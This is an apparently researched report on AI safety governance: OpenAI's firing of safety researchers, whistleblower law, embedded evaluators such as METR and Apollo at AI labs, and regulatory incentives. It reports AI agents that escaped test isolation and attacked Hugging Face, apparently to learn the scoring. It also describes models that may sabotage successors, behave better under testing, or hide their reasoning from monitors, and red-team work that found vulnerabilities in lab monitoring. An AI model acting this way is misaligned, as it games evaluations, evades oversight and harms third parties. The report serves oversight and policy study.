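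OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it had found a significant breach of trust beyond what their letter described. It denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns, and said it agreed that the whole industry, including OpenAI, needed to commit to keeping models monitorable. It told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A spokeswoman told the Journal that Signal was not an approved channel but that its use wasn't the only reason for the firings, and that OpenAI did not object to Wang's access to the email account in itself.

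OpenAI has since referred to a "pattern of misconduct" without publishing the details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Outsiders therefore don't know which policies the researchers broke, what information was involved, who received it, or whether OpenAI has any evidence connecting them to the story in The Information. They also don't know who decided to fire the researchers, or whether the board's Safety and Security Committee examined the decision.

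Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks OpenAI's stated reasons for firing the researchers were probably pretexts, because the reasons were weak and differed from person to person even though the firings were simultaneous. The differing reasons are suspicious, but an investigation that found three separate violations would also have produced them. Somebody does seem to have leaked information about Astra, and disappearing messages remove evidence that could have cleared or incriminated the researchers. Korbak says such messages are standard security practice in Silicon Valley.

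OpenAI may also have harmed dissent unintentionally. Safety researchers talk to outside safety organisations more than most employees do, so an investigation that looks for unusual outside contacts will pick out many safety researchers, whatever its purpose. Balesni said part of him hoped the investigation had just been badly run by people who were paranoid and short of sleep after a difficult summer.

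The motive matters less to the remaining employees, who need to know what could get them fired. Suppose an evaluator thinks a frank conversation with an approved auditor carries a 2% risk of dismissal, which would cost her $5 million in unvested shares. The expected cost to her of the conversation is then $100,000. If clear written rules reduced the risk to 0.1%, that cost would fall to $5,000. Korbak has asked companies to write such rules, which would also make it easier for OpenAI to prove that somebody had broken them.

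### Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned shortly after METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack, which he said shocked him. In a warning that spread widely online, he said some AI researchers believed their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. Lawmakers noticed, and Dario Amodei and Sam Altman soon endorsed "pacing", or slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety research can keep up.

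Coxon's resignation seems to have had far more influence than one researcher's internal objection could have had, but its effect is hard to separate from that of other events that summer. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for a slowdown, and METR's report would have alarmed people anyway. His warning was also about the industry as a whole, so while it could alert the public to insiders' fears, it couldn't help a regulator decide which model to examine.

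David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch, which outsiders rely on. He resigned after the three dismissals. In an Atlantic essay titled *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, he argued that the company was sprinting from one launch to the next without taking enough care. Mint reports that he attributed this to "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise".

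Robinson didn't think rules and laws would be enough. He wanted AI companies to learn from safety experts in other fields, and Business Today reports that he compared the precautions AI needs with those in nuclear power and aviation. He also wanted new scientific methods for ensuring that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, and he wanted these methods before anyone builds significantly more capable models.

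OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. It also said it paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down. The 11-day pause in September and the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra support this. But a company can pause after an incident and still be too optimistic the rest of the time, which was Robinson's complaint.

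His criticism was more informative than a general warning because he knew how OpenAI presented its evidence. But it was a judgement about culture, which is harder for outsiders to check than a claim that OpenAI had left a particular test out of a report. OpenAI will have to replace him, and a successor who found its culture reckless would be less likely to take the job. Its safety chief, Johannes Heidecke, had already left, though Mint doesn't give his reasons.

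### The exit agreements of 2024

Robinson and Coxon could criticise the industry publicly as soon as they left. Two years earlier, in 2024, OpenAI asked a departing researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that he refused, putting nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on its non-disparagement agreements.

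An agreement like this makes resignations a less reliable source of information for outsiders. If ten people leave and none of them says anything critical, the public can't tell whether they were satisfied or had sold their right to complain. The criticism that does appear is also skewed, because it comes only from people who are rich or unusually determined.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, while many of the dangers the signatories feared weren't yet illegal.

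Several other departures from OpenAI have led to similar disputes. In April 2024, the company fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing.

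These cases can't show how often AI companies suppress dissent. Three dismissals would be alarming if only ten people at OpenAI had raised serious concerns that year, but much less so if a thousand had, and nobody outside the company knows the number. Journalists also rarely hear about objections that persuaded a manager, which makes companies look worse than they are, or about employees who decided to keep quiet, which makes companies look better. It is therefore unclear whether the reported cases overstate or understate the problem.

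### Who the law protects, and for what

California has the most specific American law on this. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger, or making them sign contracts that prevent such reports. It protects employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That would normally cover an evaluator, but not an independent contractor or a salesperson who happened to learn of a danger. Robinson, who wrote about safety tests, might have had to argue that his job qualified.

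She must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, this means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The second is that the developer has broken SB 53 itself, for example by making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. She can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, her manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. (Separately, California protects employees in general who report violations of the law.)

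The European Union protects a wider group of people. Since August 2026, its general directive on whistleblowers has covered reports that a company has broken the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The directive applies to contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as current staff, and it can protect someone who goes public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. It also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically breaking it. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, so ignoring a serious danger may be a violation. But whistleblowers have to rely on the national laws that implement the directive, and those laws would probably be little help to an employee in San Francisco whose American employer fires her.

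No US federal law specifically protects whistleblowers at AI companies. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law, security flaws that might let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

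An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and then go to a federal court, as Whistleblower Network News explains. She could get her job back, twice her lost pay, and compensation for other losses. No employment contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration. Double pay might still not cover her losses. If she earned $500,000 a year and was out of work for two years, she would receive $2 million, while her unvested shares might have been worth $5 million. She would have to persuade the court to count the shares among her other losses.

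The bill has made little progress. The Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions on the day Grassley introduced it. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* listed no further action as of June 2026. That month, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Legal 500 described it as still pending on 5 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers were still negotiating what to include in the defence bill at the start of December. If the protections don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, their supporters will have to introduce them again.

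### Dangers that break no law

The main advantage of Grassley's bill is that an employee wouldn't need to identify a broken law. Sayidali and colleagues, who are campaigning for stronger protections, think it is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee if she had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body. The federal statute that protects warnings about "substantial and specific" dangers covers only government employees, and most state laws, though not New York's, cover only reports of violations. SB 53 would probably not have protected her either, unless she had reason to expect an attack that would kill or seriously injure dozens of people or cause enormous damage.

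The following table applies SB 53 and the proposed federal act to some invented cases. In each case, the employee is an evaluator in California who makes a report to an official named in the law. A court might decide some of them differently.

| What she reports | Does SB 53 protect her? | Would the federal act? |
|---|---|---|
| Her company published a false account of its models' catastrophic risks | Yes | Yes, if it also broke federal law or failed to deal with a substantial and specific danger |
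| A new model could soon help terrorists kill hundreds of people, but the company has broken no rule | Yes | Yes |
| A badly secured test could let AI agents break into a hospital's systems, causing $20 million in damage and endangering a few patients | Probably not | Probably |
| A new design would make future models harder to monitor | Probably not | Probably not, because the danger isn't specific |

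The last case resembles the one that Balesni raised inside OpenAI. Adopting a design that hides a model's reasoning might be among the most important safety decisions a company makes, but it doesn't threaten any particular person on any particular day. By the time the danger is specific enough to report, the company may have built several products around the design.

Neither law does much to protect someone who takes her concerns to a journalist or a nonprofit such as METR. SB 53 doesn't include them among the people an employee can safely report to, and LegisLetter describes the federal bill as protecting warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or an employee's own boss. Korbak and Balesni might therefore have had little protection under either law, even if OpenAI had fired them only for their conversations with outside researchers.

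Broader protection would have drawbacks. An employee who expects to lose her job for poor work could make a safety report first, and her manager might then be afraid to dismiss her. Officials could also receive hundreds of vague warnings and miss the important one. Requiring a reasonable belief in a substantial and specific danger screens out some of these reports, along with honest warnings about dangers that nobody yet understands well.

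### Secrets that companies have good reason to keep

AI companies have good reasons to stop employees from sharing everything they know. Rivals and more dangerous thieves would like to copy their designs. Weeks before the October dismissals were reported, police arrested a Saudi national for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI, according to The Free Press Journal. Two senators have proposed a law that would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report how they vet staff and prevent insiders from stealing models. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) explains that suppliers would also have to report acute national security risks within 72 hours. A company can't meet such requirements while letting every worried employee decide which secrets to share.

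Secrecy can protect safety. If a company discovers a design that makes models more powerful but harder to monitor, publishing the details as a warning could help competitors build it. Pachocki's worry about a race towards such models is a reason to keep the design secret. It is also a reason for the industry to agree not to use the design, as Balesni proposed, but other companies can't easily agree to avoid a design they don't know about.

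The risk of a leak rises with the number of people who learn a secret. If each person independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 5% when an employee tells five officials and about 95% when she tells 300 people. Companies therefore have a much stronger argument against disclosures to the press than against confidential reports to a few officials trained to handle them. American law already makes this distinction. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets an employee reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law, so it leaves the same gap for lawful dangers.

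Outside evaluators can also receive secrets under agreed rules, so an employee does not have to choose between silence and a leak. In October, Anthropic announced that METR's staff would get access similar to that of Anthropic employees, and told its employees to share information with them. It excluded some categories of information, including model architectures, because it considered the risk of a leak too high. An Anthropic employee worried about a design that hides a model's reasoning would still need permission to explain the design to METR.

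## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

The METR staff at Anthropic are embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its systems and staff. Embedded evaluators can tell governments and the public things that outsiders would otherwise have to take on trust. They don't depend on the developer's managers for promotion, and they haven't spent a year building the model they are judging. In Holmstrom's terms, their reports are an extra signal of how carefully the company's own staff worked.

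Somebody has to choose the outside evaluator, pay her and let her into the building. If the developer does all three, she has a reason to please it, and the public has gained one more agent whose work it can't easily check. Some of the best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in western India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Traditionally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed this arrangement in a two-year experiment and reported the results in 2013 in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

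The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 factories for a new audit system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned auditors at random so that a factory couldn't choose a lenient one. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so a factory couldn't threaten to withhold the money. Technicians then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

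Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within a limit. The factories they audited then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest reduction that came mainly from the worst polluters.

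The factories presumably cleaned up because they feared the regulator, which now had accurate readings. The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced most of them together.

AI evaluation would be harder to reform in the same way. A technician can measure a chimney's dust again, but nobody can measure the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe, so nobody could pay an evaluator for estimating it accurately. A second evaluator could recheck simpler facts, such as how often a model broke out of a test environment. Gujarat also had enough auditors to assign them at random, whereas only a few organisations can assess the most advanced AI models.

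### Why testing the finished model isn't enough

The first outside evaluators of AI models worked under informal arrangements. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that companies gave METR some non-public access and free computing power, but did not formally commit to letting it test future models. METR's predecessor had said that to judge GPT-4 reliably, it would need to test the final version and train the model further itself.

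OpenAI later broadened this testing. For GPT-5, outsiders tested the model's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive people, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. But outsiders across the industry often saw only the finished model, shortly before release.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model is too late. A model could sabotage its successor inside the company months before the public hears of either. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone. And a model may behave better if it recognises a test. Apollo points out that tests of a finished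 model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

METR published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. For that report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning, as Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* recounts. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence it used.

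### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated July's break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

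Hugging Face could study the attack on its own systems, but the AI agents' messages and reasoning were in OpenAI's logs. OpenAI could have published the same findings itself, though readers would have had less reason to believe its account of the motives because its own AI agents had carried out the attack.

The three investigators initially had two days on site and returned twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.) To read everything in ten-hour days on site, the investigators would have had to read more than six messages or files a minute.

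They therefore gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The public was relying on investigators who could only partly check the AI agents they used.

It is hard to tell how much OpenAI's wish to protect its intellectual property affected the findings. The inquiry focused on how the AI agents behaved, reasoned and cooperated. To explain why people at OpenAI had let the agents run with such weak monitoring, an investigator would also have to question managers and read their messages.

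### The September pledges

On 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators as the first of three steps towards a slower and safer race, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to this step, which, unlike the other two, did not depend on rival companies or governments. Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment, and promised evaluators "employee-like access".

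Ten days later, OpenAI explained what it wanted from outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a document built around safety cases. Assessors would examine whether the evidence in a safety case holds up, whether staff followed its conditions, and whether training rewards a model for deception. But a company would get time to fix problems before an assessor published them, and could ask for redactions. The delay is sensible for a security hole, since publishing it early could help an attacker, but it would mostly protect the company if the assessor had found that the company skipped a test.

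The negotiations were difficult. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. The conflict is hard to avoid because the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger, as with a new design that makes a model's reasoning harder to read.

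The fear of leaks also has some basis. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and, in a separate incident, had systematically probed its infrastructure. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They do not have access to model architecture, customer data, or legally privileged information.

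Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly challenge them as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

That right to object is valuable because readers can't tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing finding. Suppose a company removes 20 passages from a report, of which 16 contain real trade secrets and 4 contain embarrassing findings. Readers who see only the gaps would have to assume that each has a 20% chance of hiding something embarrassing. If the evaluator accepts the 16 and disputes the other 4, readers know which gaps to ask about. The company then gains much less from hiding the findings, if the evaluator is willing to criticise its host.

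METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is creating:

| Tier | What the evaluator receives | Does it need Anthropic's approval to publish? |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough information for a narrow investigation | Yes |
| Second | More information | No, though Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can dispute publicly |
| Third | Access similar to an employee's | No, with similar rules on redactions |

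SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it may later expand SecureBio's access and publication rights. Tight control is easier to justify for this subject than for most others, since a careless sentence could help somebody make a weapon. But it also lets Anthropic block an outside report on one of the most serious dangers its models pose. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and is talking to Hugging Face.

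Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that banks get whole teams of inspectors and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic has about 880 employees for each METR evaluator. Krell sells security services, so he has some interest in more auditing, but the amount of material to review is a real problem, as the Hugging Face inquiry showed. Bank inspectors also work for a regulator that the bank didn't choose and can't dismiss.

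### OpenAI's four assessors

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced on 16 November that it had signed agreements with four organisations, each with a different job.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether the company's models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides this into four questions: whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the team will get relevant code, data and training results, and will be able to question versions of a model saved partway through training.

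METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within the access OpenAI agrees to. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a study of OpenAI's monitoring.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks examining whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so its work looks more like consulting than auditing, though it will publish some of what it learns.

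The arrangements at the two companies compare as follows:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Apollo | OpenAI chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve each person it sends | OpenAI chose Goodfire |
| Payment | Unclear; Anthropic provides equipment and office space | Unclear | Unclear | No fee; OpenAI covers computing and provides equipment | Unclear |
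| Access | Similar to a risk assessment employee's, with some exclusions | Agreed questions, models and periods; staff approved by OpenAI | One large training run | A handful of models and selected tests | "Deep access" to models and systems |
| Freedom to publish | No approval needed | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say | Can publish after redactions | Editorial control, but nothing on models used only internally | Will publish some findings |
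| Redaction | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce can say if this affected its conclusions | Confidential information |
| Power to stop a model | None announced | None announced | None announced | None announced | None announced |

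### When an employee talks to an assessor

Apollo's agreement puts unusual limits on its conversations with OpenAI employees. OpenAI selects whom Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest others. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches an assessor, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) explains. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that interviews matter because employees point out what outsiders have overlooked.

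*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a weekend. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it finds. If it has no access to those records, it must ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

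The rule is reasonable in one respect, because employees can be wrong about projects they know only from lunch conversations. Journalists and accountants also look for a second source. But the rule lets OpenAI choose which claims to confirm, a choice an ordinary source wouldn't have. If it confirmed every harmless claim and declined to confirm only damaging ones, readers would learn to treat each refusal as an admission. OpenAI therefore has a reason to decline some harmless claims too. If it declined 4 damaging claims and 12 harmless ones, only a quarter of its refusals would concern damaging claims.

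The approved list may have a larger effect than the publication rule. A worried employee who isn't on the list now has to expect that OpenAI will learn of her approach to the evaluators before she has explained the problem, which is frightening after the October dismissals. At Anthropic, the same employee could walk over to METR's desks, though she might still worry about being watched.

### Has OpenAI kept Altman's promise?

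OpenAI can argue that it has made a serious start. Assessors will see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, much of which outsiders rarely saw before. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, points out that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation, and expects the relationships to deepen. It also says assessors can ask to talk to employees who aren't on the approved list. Transluce and OpenAI have agreed to aim for a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader access, though they haven't settled the details. On this reading, Altman was describing where OpenAI was going, and the pilots are the first stage.

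Critics compare the agreements with the wording of Altman's pledge. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Von Arx noticed that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI fired, called Altman's words "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. He has a grievance, but he was also the technical contact for the Hugging Face inquiry, so he knows what investigators need.

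Mowshowitz takes a position between these two. He is glad that OpenAI hired credible assessors without being forced to, but he concludes that the pilots don't meet the pledge. OpenAI presented the pilots as supporting its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement from late September. It didn't mention Altman's earlier and stronger promise, which Mowshowitz takes as a sign of retreat.

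The critics are right about the first phase, in which evaluators could talk only to colleagues on an approved list and had no access to the company's chat system. Few employees work under such restrictions. It is too early to say that OpenAI has broken the promise, because the pilot could still expand. But the newness of embedded evaluation isn't a convincing excuse for the narrow terms, since Anthropic gave METR much broader access within five weeks of Amodei's essay. If the agreements for 2027 still include approved lists, Korbak's explanation will look much more likely.

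### What evaluators with inside access have found

The pilots at OpenAI have barely begun, and Transluce's was due to start in early December. Most published findings so far come from shorter visits or from METR's work at Anthropic.

In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported a similar result from OpenAI, where one METR employee and one from Redwood Research had also spent three weeks looking for weaknesses. Both companies rely heavily on monitoring to catch misbehaving models and had their own staff working on it, so these results suggest that outsiders find things that insiders miss. They don't show that the monitoring was useless, since a skilled attacker can find some weakness in almost any system.

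METR's largest published result is its November review of automated research at Anthropic, which came out five days before the company declared its threshold met. The investigation had started before Anthropic announced METR's new access, so the review can't be credited entirely to embedding. In October, METR had published a review of another chapter of the same risk report, on misalignment.

These findings were awkward for the companies, which is some evidence that METR doesn't simply reassure its hosts. The evidence is weak because outsiders can't compare what METR published with everything it saw. The Gujarat researchers could expose false reports because they sent technicians to repeat the measurements, and no one has checked METR's work that way.

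### Whom the evaluators depend on

A company can bias an assessment just by choosing the assessor, even if every assessor is honest. Suppose five evaluators have a 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 30% chance of noticing a particular flaw. If somebody assigned one at random, as in Gujarat, the chance of finding the flaw would be 66%. A company that knew the evaluators' records and wanted a review with few findings would choose the last one, reducing the chance to 30%, while a company that wanted to find the flaw would choose the first.

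OpenAI doesn't appear to have looked for the most lenient assessors, since it chose METR again after METR had published a detailed account of what OpenAI's AI agents did to Hugging Face. But assessors know that a company can decide not to choose them again after an unwelcome report.

Payment may be less of a problem here than it was in Gujarat. Transluce isn't taking money from OpenAI for its pilot, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. These organisations mainly need access from the companies. An evaluator who believes that her work makes a catastrophe less likely might soften one criticism so that she can return next year, much like the employee who keeps quiet to stay involved in decisions. The researchers in Gujarat could have auditors paid from a central pool instead of by the factories, but only a developer can grant access to its internal systems.

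Goodfire has a different conflict of interest. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's owners value their independence, but they also know that OpenAI, which they are assessing, might make another offer.

Any assessor's staff may hope for a job at the developer. In Tirole's collusion model, a promised job would work much like a bribe. OpenAI's protocols for the pilots include disclosures of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which can make such a promise less useful.

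Outside evaluators, like a company's own safety staff, can have reasons to exaggerate risks. Donors who fund research on dangerous AI may give less if the studies keep finding that everything is under control. Rechecks would also help here, because a second team could find out whether an alarming result was real.

Some proposals would reduce the companies' control. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators test specific safety claims and report their findings publicly. Apollo warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. In January 2026, AVERI, an institute that Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, proposed four levels of assurance for AI audits, ranging from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that should work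 even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. A six-week pilot with models and staff that the company has approved belongs near the lower end of that range.

A central pool on the Gujarat model would go further. Developers could pay into a fund run by a third party, which would assign qualified evaluators to companies and occasionally send a second team to repeat their work. With so few qualified organisations, the assignment couldn't be very random, and each developer would have to trust people it hadn't chosen with its secrets. But even if the fund had only three acceptable evaluators to choose from, a developer would be less able to punish one that criticised it.

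Better reports would still need to reach someone who can act on them. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, including what OpenAI removes from the public version and the results on internal models that Transluce can't publish. That committee can reportedly delay a launch, so Transluce may have more influence through its private report than its public one.

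Evaluators also have to report their findings in time. METR's November review covered the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, 16 weeks earlier. By the time METR published it, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5.

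## How laws and regulators change internal decisions

METR had no power to stop Anthropic from using a dangerous model during those 16 weeks. But under a bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026, outside evaluators who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it to the US Department of Commerce, which could then ask a judge to halt the model.

Most laws now in force work mainly by changing what people inside a company expect to happen if they hide a danger, ignore a colleague or skip a test.

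### How a rule reaches an internal decision

A law can make concealing a danger more expensive. In the earlier reporting example, a 22.5% chance of an audit was enough to make a selfish evaluator honest, and a similar calculation applies to her employer. Suppose admitting a danger would cost a company $100 million in delayed sales. If the maximum fine for hiding it is $1 million, the company gains from hiding it even if detection is certain. If the fine is $2 billion, admitting the danger is cheaper once the chance of detection exceeds 5%.

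Laws also create records. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. An executive who has approved such a summary can't easily claim later that nobody told him about the risks. But the prospect of an investigation can make people write less down. If a company's lawyers advise evaluators to discuss a 30% chance of catastrophe only by phone, the board may know less than it did before the law. A rule that specifies what the record must contain, such as a numerical estimate, makes it harder to keep that information out of writing.

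Laws strengthen the position of safety staff because executives can't waive legal requirements. An evaluator who wants another week of testing has a better case if releasing the model without the results would break the law. Anthropic calls its own safety policy an "internal forcing function" for much the same reason, but the company could rewrite that policy and has done so. SB 53 only partly solves this problem. It requires a developer to follow its published safety framework, but executives can still drop a requirement from the framework if the company publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

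Finally, a law can remove the disadvantage of being the only careful company. Suppose two companies each expect to earn $10 billion from a new model, and safeguards cost $1 billion. A company that skips them while its rival doesn't will launch first and take $2 billion of the rival's profit. Each company that skips them also costs both companies an expected $1.5 billion, because an accident would frighten customers away from the whole industry. A company's profit then depends on both decisions:

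| | Its rival adds safeguards | Its rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| It adds safeguards | $9 billion | $5.5 billion |
| It skips them | $10.5 billion | $7 billion |

Each company earns $1.5 billion more by skipping the safeguards, whatever its rival does, so both skip them and earn $7 billion. An expected penalty of more than $1.5 billion for skipping them would make both companies add safeguards and earn $9 billion. A company in this position might sincerely lobby for a law requiring safeguards that it would never add voluntarily.

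The companies could try to agree among themselves instead, but this carries a legal risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development. A law can bind competitors without an agreement between them, although an American law may not reach Chinese companies.

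### What the laws require

The main laws and proposals differ most in who checks the company's claims:

| Measure | Main duty | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start | Can anyone use it to stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Assess and reduce severe risks, and report serious incidents; the voluntary code explains how | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Yes, the Commission can restrict or withdraw it in the EU |
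| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish reports on new models, and report critical incidents | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports; the attorney general enforces | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | No |
| California's SB 813, as proposed in 2025 | None; developers could volunteer for certification | Private bodies approved by the state | Loss of certification, which would help in defending lawsuits | None set by the 2025 proposal | No |
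| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | A state oversight office; the attorney general enforces | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 | No |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Safety audits, as well as transparency and incident reports | Auditors | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| White House accord | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | An auditor that the company works with | None | Signed in September 2026 | No |

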